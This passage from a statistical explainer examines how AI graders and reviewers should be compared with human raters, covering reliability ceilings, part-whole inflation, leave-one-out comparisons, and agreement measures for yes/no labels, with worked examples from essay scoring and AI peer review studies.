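The estimated ceiling was never more than 0.011 above the QWK that the true scores reached. In a second simulation, Uto's approximation for converting correlations into QWK was off by 0.005 on average. These results confirm that the algebra still holds after scores are rounded to whole marks. They can't show that real raters err independently, because Uto generated the simulated errors independently. The simulation also had no third rater whose marks could be used to check the human-like value directly.

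Uto then applied the formulas to ASAP and ELLIPSE, the two essay collections from the first section. Uto also trained BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt for scoring, on the human marks and took published results for two stronger systems, NPCR and MTAA, for comparison. The table gives average QWK.

| Collection | Human-human | Human-like value | Theoretical ceiling | BERT | Stronger system |
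|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.752 | 0.817 (NPCR) |
| ELLIPSE | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.538 | 0.685 (MTAA) |

The ELLIPSE values are almost exactly what the formulas give for two raters with a ρ1 of 0.50. BERT's 0.538 is higher than the human-human 0.501, so by the usual standard it exceeds human performance. But another human rater, compared with the same averages, should reach about 0.577. BERT scored higher than human-human agreement on five of the six traits (all except cohesion) but didn't reach the human-like value on any of them.

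BERT ranked the essays about as well as one rater would, so poor ranking doesn't explain most of its shortfall. Its average correlation with the human scores was 0.571, close to the human-like value of 0.577, and on four traits it was higher. QWK also penalises scores with the wrong average or spread, and Uto rounded BERT's scores before computing it. A third human rater's QWK would also fall slightly, because one person's marks are more spread out than an average of two. With a ρ1 of 0.50, the reduction is about 1%, from 0.577 to 0.571. BERT's marks were still further from the human marks than a rater's would be, though a developer could probably recover some of the difference by rescaling them.

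MTAA's 0.685 is well above the human-like value, and MTAA exceeded that value on every trait. Uto warns that the result isn't strictly comparable, because MTAA's developers merged the official training and test essays and split them again. Uto computed the human-like value and tested BERT on the official test set of 2,571 essays. The new split could explain part of the 0.108 lead but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

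On ASAP, the averages hide large differences between the eight essay questions. BERT passed human-human agreement on five questions but reached the human-like value on only three. On question 5, for example, BERT scored 0.779, above the 0.753 between humans but below the 0.804 expected of a third rater. NPCR passed the human-like value on five questions, but its target probably differed slightly from Uto's on most of them, because the official ASAP score is sometimes the higher or lower of the two marks, not their average. The targets match on questions 1 and 7, where NPCR scored 0.856 and 0.838 against human-like values of 0.777 and 0.778.

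Uto concludes that in many settings current software may already agree with human scores about as well as one rater does, though it is still well below the theoretical ceiling. The results support this for the stronger systems. Uto doesn't give margins of error for the human-like values, so small differences, such as BERT's 0.592 against 0.597 on grammar, could easily be due to chance.

### The AI Scientist's reviewer

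A well-known claim about AI peer review depends on the same mismatched comparison. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented a system that writes machine learning papers and an automated reviewer, built on GPT-4o, that scores them. The researchers tested the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, a large AI conference whose reviews are public. The scores of two randomly chosen human reviewers of the same paper correlated at 0.14, while the AI's score correlated at 0.18 with the average score of all the paper's reviewers. Lu, Lu and colleagues concluded that the AI's reviews align more closely with the average reviewer score than individual reviewers align with each other.

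Taken literally, that sentence describes the two numbers correctly. It doesn't show that the AI was a better reviewer than a person, because a person would also correlate more highly with an average than with one colleague. If we take 0.14 as ρ1 and assume four reviewers per paper, their average has a reliability of 0.39. A fifth human reviewer should then correlate with that average at √(0.14 × 0.39), or 0.23, which is higher than the AI's 0.18. With three reviewers per paper, the figure would be 0.21. Conversely, an AI that correlates at 0.18 with the average should correlate at only 0.11 or 0.12 with a single reviewer, compared with 0.14 between humans.

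So the AI probably matched the consensus slightly less well than one human reviewer did, though the data can't establish this. With 500 papers, the usual 95% intervals are about 0.05 to 0.22 for the human figure and 0.09 to 0.26 for the AI's.

The version of this work published in *Nature*, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), uses a different test. It replaces GPT-4o with a newer model, o4-mini, which writes five reviews and combines them into a decision. The main text compares accept-or-reject decisions, not scores. The human figures come from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, another AI conference, in which two independent committees judged the same submissions.

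This choice is fairer in one respect, because the AI has to match a committee's decision and the human figure also measures how well one committee matches another. It is also demanding, because an AI that matched committees as well as they match each other would be doing better than one reviewer. Under the basic model, the means of two separate panels correlate at ρk, which is 0.75 for panels of three teachers, while a single teacher correlates at only 0.61 with a panel's mean.

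The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that it would reject. The automated reviewer scored 0.69 on papers from 2017 to 2024, which may have been in o4-mini's training data. On papers from 2025, which could not have been, it scored 0.66, the same as the human committees, but its errors were very different. It accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the committees. This was offset by its lower error rate on accepted papers, of which it rejected 17%, compared with 52% for the committees.

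Lu and colleagues also report that the AI outperformed humans on F1, a score that combines the share of accepted papers a reviewer finds with the share of its acceptances that are right. The AI scored 0.62 on the older papers and 0.67 on those from 2025, while the committees scored 0.49. The committees' score isn't directly comparable because it comes from NeurIPS papers, and F1 tends to be higher when a conference accepts more of its submissions. The committees' error rates imply that about 26% of the NeurIPS papers were accepted, compared with 44% of the 2025 ICLR sample. With the same error rates on the ICLR papers, the committees' F1 would be about 0.57, and a reviewer that accepted everything would score 0.61. The AI's 0.67 is still the highest, but its lead over the committees shrinks from 0.18 to 0.10. Balanced accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the acceptance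 rate in this way.

### A rater compared with a mean that includes that rater

A different mistake, correlating each rater with a panel mean that includes that rater's own scores, makes people look too good. The rater's random errors are then on both sides of the comparison, which raises the correlation. Statisticians call this part-whole inflation.

Take a panel of three teachers with a ρ1 of 0.50. Each teacher's marks have a variance of 1.0 and a covariance of 0.5 with each colleague's. One teacher's covariance with the panel mean is therefore (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.67. The mean itself has a variance of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so the correlation is 0.67 / 0.82 = 0.82. With the mean of the other two teachers, it is only √(0.50 × 0.67) = 0.58. For a panel of any size, the inflated correlation is:

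correlation with own panel's mean = √((1 + (k − 1) × ρ1) / k)

A rater's correlation with a panel mean that includes their own score is above zero even if ρ1, the correlation between two raters, is zero. Three teachers who marked at random would each correlate at 0.58 with their panel's mean, which is as high as a real teacher's correlation with two colleagues.

The inflated figure is an unfair comparison for an AI, because the AI has no mark in the mean. An AI whose scores correlate at 0.90 with the true scores is a much better grader than any of these teachers, but it would correlate at only 0.78 with the panel mean and so seem worse than the teachers, who correlate at 0.82. In a panel of three, when ρ1 is below 0.25, even a perfect AI would correlate less with the mean than the raters do. The three law students, with a ρ1 of 0.09, should each correlate at 0.63 with their own average, while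 an AI could be expected to reach at most 0.48. The inflation is small in large panels. For the 80 people who rated spoken English in the previous section, including the rater in the mean would raise the expected correlation only from 0.60 to 0.62.

Part-whole inflation can also occur when the target is a decision rather than an average. In *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, Jiang and Ng describe an AI reviewer and test how well its scores predict which papers ICLR 2025 accepted. They use AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. A single human reviewer's score had an AUC of 0.84, and the AI's had 0.75. Jiang and Ng point out that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the conference based its decisions partly on the human scores. A fair human figure would have to come from a reviewer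 whose score the conference never saw.

### Leave-one-out comparison

The remedy is to take each rater out of the panel before making the comparison. With three teachers, the steps are:

1. Correlate the first teacher's marks with the average of the second and third.
2. Do the same for each of the other teachers.
3. Average the three correlations to get the human figure.
4. Correlate the AI's scores with the same three two-teacher averages, and average the results.

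Studies often skip the last step and compare the AI with the mean of the whole panel, while comparing each rater with the mean of the others. This still gives the AI a small false advantage. An AI exactly as good as a teacher would correlate at 0.61 with the mean of all three teachers, while the teachers' leave-one-out correlation is 0.58, because a mean of two ratings contains more error than a mean of three. The difference matters in small panels but shrinks quickly as panels grow.

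*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* compares models with a leave-one-out human figure. 304 people rated how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given feature, such as a chiselled jawline. For the human figure, the study correlates each person's ratings with the mean of everyone else's, then averages these correlations. For each model's figure, it correlates the model's ratings with the mean of all the human ratings. That mean includes one more rater, which can raise a model's correlation by at most 3%, as there are about 17 ratings per feature for each gender.

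The study tested 16 LLMs. Their correlations were mostly around or above the leave-one-out figure for women and non-binary people, and lower for men. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, 0.669. The leave-one-out figure measures a typical rater, as an appendix explains, so a model can exceed it. The appendix also describes this figure as a ceiling, alongside the true ceiling of √ρk.

Another remedy is to compare both the AI and the humans with single raters instead of a panel mean. *Judge's Verdict* first correlates an AI judge's scores with the mean of three annotators, but uses this only to eliminate poor judges. It then calculates the judge's kappa with each annotator and compares the average of these kappas with the human-human figure of 0.801. In one example from the paper, a judge has a correlation of 0.88 with the mean and an average kappa of 0.79 with the individuals. Comparing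 0.88 with 0.801 would suggest that the judge agrees with the humans more than they agree with each other, but its average kappa is slightly below theirs.

Comparing with single raters is simple and needs no assumptions about panel size, but each comparison is noisier. Jiang and Ng tested their AI reviewer on 147 papers and found a Spearman correlation of 0.42 between the AI and one human reviewer, and 0.41 between two humans. The comparison is matched because both figures compare one reviewer with one other, and their conclusion that the system is approaching human-level performance is suitably modest. With so few papers, the AI's true correlation could be from about 0.28 to 0.54.

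### The same items and independent raters

The human figure should also come from the same items as the AI's, because reliability depends on how much the items differ. This can conflict with the need for a large sample. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), two AI models reviewed 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.26 with those of single human reviewers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.12. Human reviewers of the same 60 papers correlated at 0.14 with each other. Across the whole conference they correlated at 0.18, which is a more precise figure because it comes from over 112,000 pairs of reviews, but it covers a different set of papers. The choice doesn't change the result here, because GPT-5.1's correlation is higher than both human figures and Claude Sonnet 4.5's is lower than both. The paper advises caution because the sample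 is so small.

Human-human agreement at ICLR was 0.18 in this study and 0.41 in Jiang and Ng's, which used papers from the year before. Timing is a more likely cause of the gap than the studies' use of different kinds of correlation, which alone is unlikely to explain it. The 0.18 comes from scores that reviewers gave before the authors replied, and reviewers often change their scores in the discussion that follows. If the 0.41 comes from scores after discussion, the reviewers had already influenced each other.

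Discussion can improve scores, for example when one reviewer points out a flaw that another missed. But it also makes reviewers' remaining errors more alike, so the correlation between their scores overstates the reliability of one person working alone. An AI that took no part in the discussion then has to match the level of agreement between people who did.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, designed their study to avoid this. They themselves coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and gave 13 LLMs the same written instructions. They didn't discuss difficult cases or look anything up, because that could have given them shared interpretations that the instructions didn't contain. Recent LLMs agreed with the three coders about as much as the coders agreed with each other. Nakamura and colleagues contrast their method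 with a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, whose coders labelled 20 texts and settled their disagreements before continuing. That may have made the coders agree more, and it gave them information that the LLMs didn't have.

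## Why an AI can agree with a rater more than another rater does

Two teachers who mark the same essay sometimes miss its true score in opposite directions. If the true score is 3 and the teachers give 2 and 4, they are two points apart, but an AI that gives 3.2 is 1.2 points from one teacher and 0.8 from the other. On another essay, both teachers may score half a point too high, and the AI may then be further from them than they are from each other. Over a few hundred essays, the AI agrees with a teacher more than a colleague does if its errors are smaller than the colleague's.

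### The condition

Let q be the AI's correlation with the true scores. If the AI's errors are independent of the raters' errors, the attenuation formula gives:

AI's correlation with one rater = q × √ρ1

For a second human rater, the correlation with the true scores is √ρ1 instead of q, so two raters correlate at √ρ1 × √ρ1 = ρ1. The AI therefore agrees with a rater more than another rater does when q × √ρ1 is greater than ρ1. Dividing both sides by √ρ1 leaves a simple condition:

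q > √ρ1

This solves the opening puzzle. The two teachers have a ρ1 of 0.50, so each correlates at 0.71 with the true scores. The AI has a q of 0.80, and 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57, which is higher than the 0.50 between the teachers. (The earlier value of 0.81 for this AI came from dividing the rounded 0.57 by the unrounded √0.50.)

Under these assumptions, an AI that agrees with individual raters more than they agree with each other is closer to the consensus than a single rater is. It may still be further from the consensus than the average of a small panel. For example, the average of two teachers' scores correlates at 0.82 with the true scores, slightly higher than the AI's 0.80.

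Whether the condition holds depends on the raters as much as on the AI. The table shows how an AI with a q of 0.80 would compare with raters of different reliability.

| Human-human correlation (ρ1) | q needed to out-agree | AI's correlation with one rater if q = 0.80 | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
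| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 | −0.14 |

With raters as noisy as the law students who graded legal analyses (ρ1 = 0.09), an AI needs a q of just over 0.30 to agree with a rater more than another rater does. With very reliable raters, the AI needs to be almost perfect, and even a perfect AI would lead by only 0.05 when ρ1 is 0.90.

If some raters are more reliable than others, an AI can agree with them more on average than they agree with each other and still be worse than the best of them. The careful and careless teachers from the first section had reliabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, and their marks correlated at 0.47. An AI with a q of 0.70 would correlate at 0.57 with the careful teacher and 0.40 with the careless one, for an average of 0.49, which is above 0.47. But the careful teacher correlates at 0.82 with the true scores and is a much better marker than the AI. You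 can see this by comparing agreement with each teacher separately, because the careful teacher agrees with the careless one more (0.47) than the AI does (0.40).

All of this assumes that the AI doesn't share the raters' errors, which would raise its agreement with them.

### Learning the average from noisy marks

Software that learns from human marks can end up closer to the true scores than those marks are, because of how developers train it. They often adjust it to minimize the squared error, which is the average squared gap between its predictions and the human marks.

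Suppose six essays look the same to the software, and six teachers give them 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. If the software predicts 3 for all of them, the squared gaps add up to 2. If it predicts 3.5, they add up to 3.5, and if it predicts 4, they add up to 8. The best prediction is always the average mark, because for any prediction c:

average of (X − c)² = variance of X + (average of X − c)²

The software can't change the variance of the marks, so it can only reduce the second term, which is zero when c equals the average mark. The average mark for essays of this kind, which statisticians call a conditional average, is also their average true score, because the teachers' errors average to zero. The software can learn this average even if every essay has only one mark, because the errors cancel across similar essays.

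Real essays are never identical, so software has to learn from essays that are only partly alike. A linear regression, for example, predicts a mark by weighting several features, such as vocabulary or the number of spelling mistakes, and every essay helps to estimate every weight. If it estimates 10 weights from 1,000 marks, the random error left in its predictions for those essays has, on average, 10/1,000, or 1%, of the variance of the error in a single mark. A model with millions of adjustable numbers needs safeguards against memorising the marks, because a model that memorises them also reproduces their errors.

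More training marks can't make up for missing information. If the software has the same information about two essays with different true scores, it will give both the same prediction. Even with unlimited training data, q can't exceed the square root of the share of true-score variance that the software's information accounts for. A q of 0.80 corresponds to a share of 64%. Squaring both sides of the condition for out-agreeing shows that software at this limit out-agrees the raters if the share is larger than ρ1. For the two teachers, the share would have to be more than half.

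Software that predicts averages can seem to fall short of human raters on QWK only because nobody rescaled its scores. Averages vary less than individual marks, and QWK penalises differences in spread. If the teachers' marks have a variance of 1.0 and their true scores a variance of 0.5, the predictions of software with a q of 0.80 have a variance of 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32. They correlate at 0.57 with a teacher's marks, but their QWK with that teacher is about 0.48, below the 0.50 between the teachers. If the developer stretches the predictions to the teachers' spread, QWK rises to 0.57, and the software agrees with a teacher more than another teacher does on both measures.

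### Two simulated annotators

Richie and colleagues used two simulated annotators, who labelled items yes or no, to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Each item was a single number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and the higher the number, the more likely an annotator was to answer yes. The first annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items and the second labelled the other half. Both then labelled the same 100 test items. Richie and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes/no labels, on the 1,000 training labels.

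Over 100 repetitions, the two annotators agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The average F1 was 0.58 between the annotators and 0.67 between the model and the annotators. Logistic regression minimises a different measure of error from squared error, but it also learns an average, which is the share of yes labels that each kind of item receives. The model then always gives the more likely label, while the annotators give it only most of the time.

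The two annotators followed the same rule and differed only by chance, so one annotator who labelled the test items twice would have produced the same results. An AI can therefore agree with a person more than that person agrees with themselves.

A kappa of 0.16 is lower than most projects would accept. In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues made the simulation more realistic by varying four things:

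- how consistently the annotators followed their rule, which at the highest setting raised their kappa to between 0.6 and 0.7 in some cases;
- how much more readily one annotator answered yes than the other;
- how much the annotators relied on a second variable that the model couldn't see;
- whether the model always gave the more likely label or chose its labels partly at random, as the annotators did.

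They ran 400 simulations for each of the 54 combinations and compared average F1 scores. In 46 combinations, the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. In the other eight, the annotators used the variable hidden from the model, and in seven of those the model also chose its labels partly at random.

In the eighth, the model always gave the more likely label, but the annotators were at their most consistent and the hidden variable had its largest effect, producing 20% of the variance in what they were responding to. Both annotators could see this variable, so it helped them agree with each other but not with the model. The condition above gives a similar result for continuous scores, where a model that accounts for 80% of the variance in true scores can't agree with a rater more than another rater does if the raters' reliability is above 0.80.

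Richie and colleagues chose the settings for the hidden variable so that the model would agree with a rater more than another rater does in some cases and less in others. The 46 out of 54 is therefore not an estimate of how often real software agrees more. That depends mostly on what information the software gets. For example, an AI that grades spoken answers from a transcript has no information about pronunciation, while people who grade the recordings do.

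Differences between the annotators' standards increased the model's lead. When one annotator said yes readily and the other reluctantly, the model learned a threshold about halfway between theirs, which was closer to each annotator's threshold than the two were to each other. This advantage comes from compromise rather than from random errors cancelling out.

Richie and colleagues acknowledge that their results may seem obvious because the simulations are so simple. They ran the simulations because people still believed in a human ceiling despite published counterexamples.

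### Counterexamples in medical language software

Those counterexamples came from Boguslav and Cohen, who found 20 systems, described in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between the human annotators. Four of the papers were biomedical. One system searched medical records for signs of heart attacks, and another tried to detect lies in testimony from real trials, a task people did only slightly better than chance. The systems' median score was 0.836, and the median agreement between annotators was 0.75.

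The search began with around 100 papers and kept only those in which a system outscored the annotators, so it can't show how often this happens. The 20 systems disprove a strict ceiling only if the comparisons are fair, and some may not be. Most of the papers measured the systems with F1 and compared it with an agreement score such as kappa. Boguslav and Cohen justify this by pointing out that the two are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as it often is when annotators mark phrases in a long text. When a task has only a few possible labels, chance agreement is higher and kappa is lower than F1, which favours the systems.

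The choice of human reference also matters, as it did for the AI Scientist's reviewer. In a 2015 competition to find the times of events in clinical notes, many systems scored higher than the agreement between two annotators. But developers usually train and test such systems on labels that an adjudicator settled after seeing both annotators' work. These labels probably contain fewer random errors than one annotator's, so a third annotator would also agree with them more than with another annotator's. A few systems also scored higher than the agreement between annotators and the adjudicator, which is stronger evidence. If the adjudicator had seen the annotators' labels, that comparison favoured the annotators.

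Boguslav and Cohen also collected results for systems that scored below human agreement. The annotators in those cases had a median agreement of 0.765, close to the 0.75 for systems that scored above human agreement, but the lower-scoring systems had a median score of only 0.587. Unusually careless annotators therefore don't seem to be the main reason some systems scored above human agreement. Some of the papers on those systems nevertheless treated the result as a sign that something was wrong with the annotators or their instructions.

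### Following one rule without bad days

Consistency can also raise q. A teacher may mark an essay more harshly late at night or after reading a brilliant one. A formula gives the same essay the same mark every time. Psychologists studied this effect long before LLMs existed. They built formulas that imitated human judges and tested whether the formulas did better than the judges.

The best-known study is Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970). It used data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients who each had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists looked at each patient's results on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

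For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from 11 questionnaire scores. The regression never used the diagnoses, so it could learn only how that psychologist weighed the scores. Goldberg then compared how well the psychologists' ratings and the regressions' predictions correlated with the diagnoses.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
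|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical formula imitating one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best formula imitating one psychologist | 0.43 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Formula imitating that average | 0.33 |
| Regression fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

The formula did better than the psychologist it imitated in 86% of cases. When Goldberg built each formula from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it still beat its psychologist in 72% of comparisons, so the result didn't depend on testing the formulas on the patients used to build them. But the typical gain was small, and in one of the seven groups of patients the typical psychologist was clearly better than the typical formula (0.20 compared with 0.13).

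Goldberg used an equation from earlier research to explain the gain. It splits a psychologist's correlation with the diagnosis into two parts:

psychologist's correlation = formula's correlation × consistency + valid judgement that the formula misses

Consistency here means how well the formula predicts the psychologist's own ratings, and it averaged 0.77. Multiplying the formula's 0.31 by 0.77 gives 0.24, so departing from the formula lowered the typical psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07. Some departures helped, because the psychologists noticed patterns that a weighted sum can't express, but these added back less than 0.05. That gain is surprisingly small, since Meehl had chosen this task because psychologists believed such patterns were essential to the diagnosis.

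Yntema and Torgerson (1961) found a similar result in an experiment that Goldberg describes, even though a weighted sum was the wrong rule for the task. One participant learned to judge shapes from their size, form and colour, which the experimenters had combined in a more complicated way than a weighted sum. The participant's judgements correlated at 0.84 with the right answers, but a linear formula that imitated those judgements correlated at 0.89.

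If the formulas succeed because they remove random error, they should help less where averaging has already removed most of it, and Goldberg found that they did. The average of all 29 psychologists was better than a typical formula, and a formula that imitated the average did no better than the average itself. Averaging also removes each psychologist's personal quirks, which a formula that imitates one person keeps. Software trained on marks from many teachers can remove both the quirks and the day-to-day variation. It can't remove a misconception that most of the judges share, as Cronbach and Gleser warned in a 1965 book that Goldberg quotes.

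Goldberg's comparison used diagnoses as the standard rather than other psychologists' ratings, so a formula that came closer to the diagnosis was more valid by that standard. An AI that agrees with raters more than they agree with each other is only closer to their consensus.

### Later evidence on imitating judges

Later reviews found that Goldberg's result holds for many tasks, with a modest average gain. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 tasks in 78 papers, most of them laboratory experiments. On average, human judgements correlated with the right answers at 0.55, and formulas imitating the judges correlated at 0.64. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks.

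The formulas' advantage was smaller when people had to find or work out the relevant information themselves than when the experimenters gave it to them as numbers. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people who had to find or work it out used information the researchers hadn't recorded, which corresponds to the hidden variable in Richie and colleagues' simulation. The advantage was also smaller for judges with more expertise and for those who had a chance to learn during the experiment.

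*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies that gave judges feedback, since people rarely get it in real life. In the remaining 35 studies, which covered 52 tasks, the formulas' correlations averaged 0.07 higher than the judges' (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The formulas did better on 42 of the 52 tasks. The average gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the confidence interval for experts included zero.

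A second analysis in the same paper corrected for measurement error and put the average gain at 0.23. That figure covers only 44 of the tasks and has the usual weaknesses of a correction for attenuation, so 0.07 is a safer estimate of what someone would gain in practice by replacing a judge with a formula. Experts gained more than novices in the corrected analysis, but it remains unclear which group benefits more.

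### An LLM that never saw these raters' marks

Most LLMs that act as raters have never trained on marks from the people researchers compare them with. Their training didn't minimise the gap between their scores and those marks, so the argument about squared error doesn't apply directly. LLMs do learn from text by very many writers, which may average out many individual quirks. But a panel of teachers may value different things from the average of those writers.

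An LLM can therefore apply a rule very consistently and still have a low q, because the rule isn't the raters' own. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small LLMs score 300 answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers were to questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But the scores from LLaMA-3-8B, the more consistent of the two, correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, and those from Qwen2.5-7B at only 0.340.

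Noise in the human scores can't explain this. The nine people correlated with each other at an average of 0.967, so an LLM would have needed a q above 0.98 to agree with them more than they agreed with each other. That level of human agreement is far higher than in the other collections of ratings described so far, and is worth checking on a second group of raters. Both LLMs are small and old by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer ones can do. Even so, the study clearly shows that a consistent rater can have a low q.

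Other LLMs have done much better without training on the raters' marks. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, recent LLMs given only written instructions agreed with human raters about as much as the raters agreed with each other. Instructions can bring an LLM's rule closer to the raters' rule, but researchers have to measure how close for each task and group of raters.

Run-to-run variation lowers q further. The AI in the opening example, whose runs correlate at 0.90 with each other, has a q of about 0.80 for a single run and 0.85 for an average over unlimited runs. If two runs correlated at only 0.60, the q for a single run would fall to 0.66, and the AI would correlate at 0.47 with a teacher, less than the 0.50 between two teachers. Its runs would need to correlate at 0.69 or higher for it to agree with one of these teachers more than another teacher does.

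The school could restore the AI's lead by running it three times and averaging the scores. Averaging raises the reliability from 0.60 to 0.82, according to the Spearman-Brown formula, which applies to runs as well as raters. The AI's q then rises to 0.77 and its correlation with a teacher to 0.54. More runs would help a little, but q can't go above 0.85, because averaging doesn't cancel errors that the AI repeats on every run.

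## The same reasoning for yes/no labels and pairwise choices

Many AI raters give labels instead of scores, such as whether an answer breaks a rule or which of two answers is better. The additive model fits such labels badly because it assumes that a rater's error is unrelated to the truth. Suppose raters check essays for factual mistakes and write 1 for yes and 0 for no. A rater's error can only be 0 or −1 on an essay with a mistake, and 0 or +1 on an essay without one. For raters who are right 80% of the time, the error averages −0.2 on essays with mistakes and +0.2 on the others, so it depends on the true label.

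We could keep the additive model by defining an essay's true score as the share of all possible raters who would answer yes. The errors would then average to zero, but the true score would be a percentage rather than the right answer to a yes/no question. Statisticians usually switch to a model that gives the probability of each wrong label. *EATME*, a software package for quality control, uses additive error for continuous measurements and misclassification probabilities for yes/no ones.

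### Raters who are each right 80% of the time

In the simplest version, every rater is right with probability p on every item, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between two raters = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.80, two raters agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. An AI that is right with probability a agrees with one rater with probability a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p). The table covers the case where half the items are truly yes, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement minus 1.

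| Labeller | Right | Agreement with one rater | Kappa with one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| An AI | 90% | 74% | 0.48 |
| A perfect labeller | 100% | 80% | 0.60 |

The raters' kappa with each other is (2p − 1)², and the perfect labeller's kappa with a rater is the square root of that, 2p − 1. This is the same reliability ceiling as in the additive model.

The condition for out-agreeing is also the same as before. Subtracting the raters' agreement from the AI's gives:

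AI's lead = (a − p) × (2p − 1)

As long as the raters do better than chance, the lead is positive whenever the AI is right more often than a single rater (a > p).

If one label is rare, the perfect labeller's kappa with a rater is no longer exactly the square root of the kappa between two raters. Suppose only 10% of essays contain a mistake and the raters are still right 80% of the time. They answer yes to 26% of essays, mostly by mistake, and the kappa between them falls to 0.17. The square root of that is 0.41, but the perfect labeller's kappa with a rater is only 0.35. Kappa is lower when two labellers use yes at different rates, and the perfect labeller answers yes to 10% of essays while the raters answer yes to 26%. Pearson's correlation, calculated on the zeros and ones, does give 0.41.

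### Clear and borderline items

Real items aren't all equally hard. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) assumes instead that all annotators agree on the easy items and flip a coin on the rest. Kappa then estimates the share of easy items. If two people agree on 900 of 1,000 items and use both labels equally often, their kappa is 0.80. Under this assumption, about 800 items are easy, and the two people agreed by luck on about 100 of the other 200.

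This model changes the ceiling. Suppose 36% of items are easy and annotators flip a fair coin on the other 64%. Two annotators agree on 36% + 32% = 68%, just like the raters above. But a perfect labeller also agrees with an annotator on only 68%, because no label is more likely than another to match a fair coin. Under this model, human-human agreement really is the ceiling for an AI that has to answer yes or no. (An AI that could answer "50%" for the hard items would still reach a correlation of 0.60.)

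Most sets of labels probably fall between these extremes, with many items on which people lean one way without being unanimous. When both labels are equally common, the highest kappa an AI can reach with one rater is between the raters' kappa with each other and the square root of that kappa. It equals the square root only if every item is equally hard.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's evidence for coin flips comes from annotators who marked metaphors in texts. The annotators withdrew some of their marks when they reviewed their work four to eight weeks later. This shows that they were unsure about some items, but they may still have leaned toward one answer.

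### An AI that always answers yes

The problem is worse when raters guess with a bias toward one answer. Suppose bored raters ignore the items and independently answer yes with probability 0.7. Any two of them agree on 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of items on average. An AI that always answers yes agrees with each rater on 70%, which is 12 points higher, even though it also ignores what the items contain.

Kappa can be used to detect this. Chance agreement is 58% between two raters and 70% between the AI and a rater, so kappa is 0 in both cases. The problem also shows up in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for yes and no. Two of these raters score 0.50 against each other, while the AI scores 0.41 against a rater because it never answers no.

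Raw agreement can be almost as uninformative in practice. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two AI models from the same family, working without a scoring guide, graded the severity of 171 test cases about clinical notes. They agreed on 66% of the cases, but their kappa was only 0.177.

You can't tell from kappa whether an AI matches the raters' correct labels or their mistakes. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which half the items are truly yes and the human labels are 90% correct. A perfect classifier agrees with 90% of the labels. A classifier that copies every wrong human label and makes its own mistakes on another 10% of items also agrees with 90% of the labels, but it is right on only 80% of items. If its own mistakes are split evenly between yes and no, both classifiers have a kappa of 0.80.

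### What a majority vote does to the comparison

For yes/no labels, researchers often take a majority vote instead of averaging scores. Comparing an AI with that majority, but people with each other, creates the same mismatch as comparing the AI with a panel mean. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. An AI that is right only 75% of the time agrees with the majority on 70% of items, while two raters agree with each other on 68%. But the AI would agree with a single rater on 65% of items, and a fourth rater would agree with the majority on 74%.

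A majority vote also increases the share of the more common label. With the bored raters, the majority of five answers yes to 84% of items, so the AI that always answers yes now scores 84%, even though its answers are the same.

Resnick and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a classifier with one rater at a time and averaging the results. Their main argument concerns matters of opinion. If 60% of people find each joke in a collection funny, a classifier that always answers "funny" agrees with a single rater 60% of the time on average, but its agreement with a panel's majority vote approaches 100% as the panel grows.

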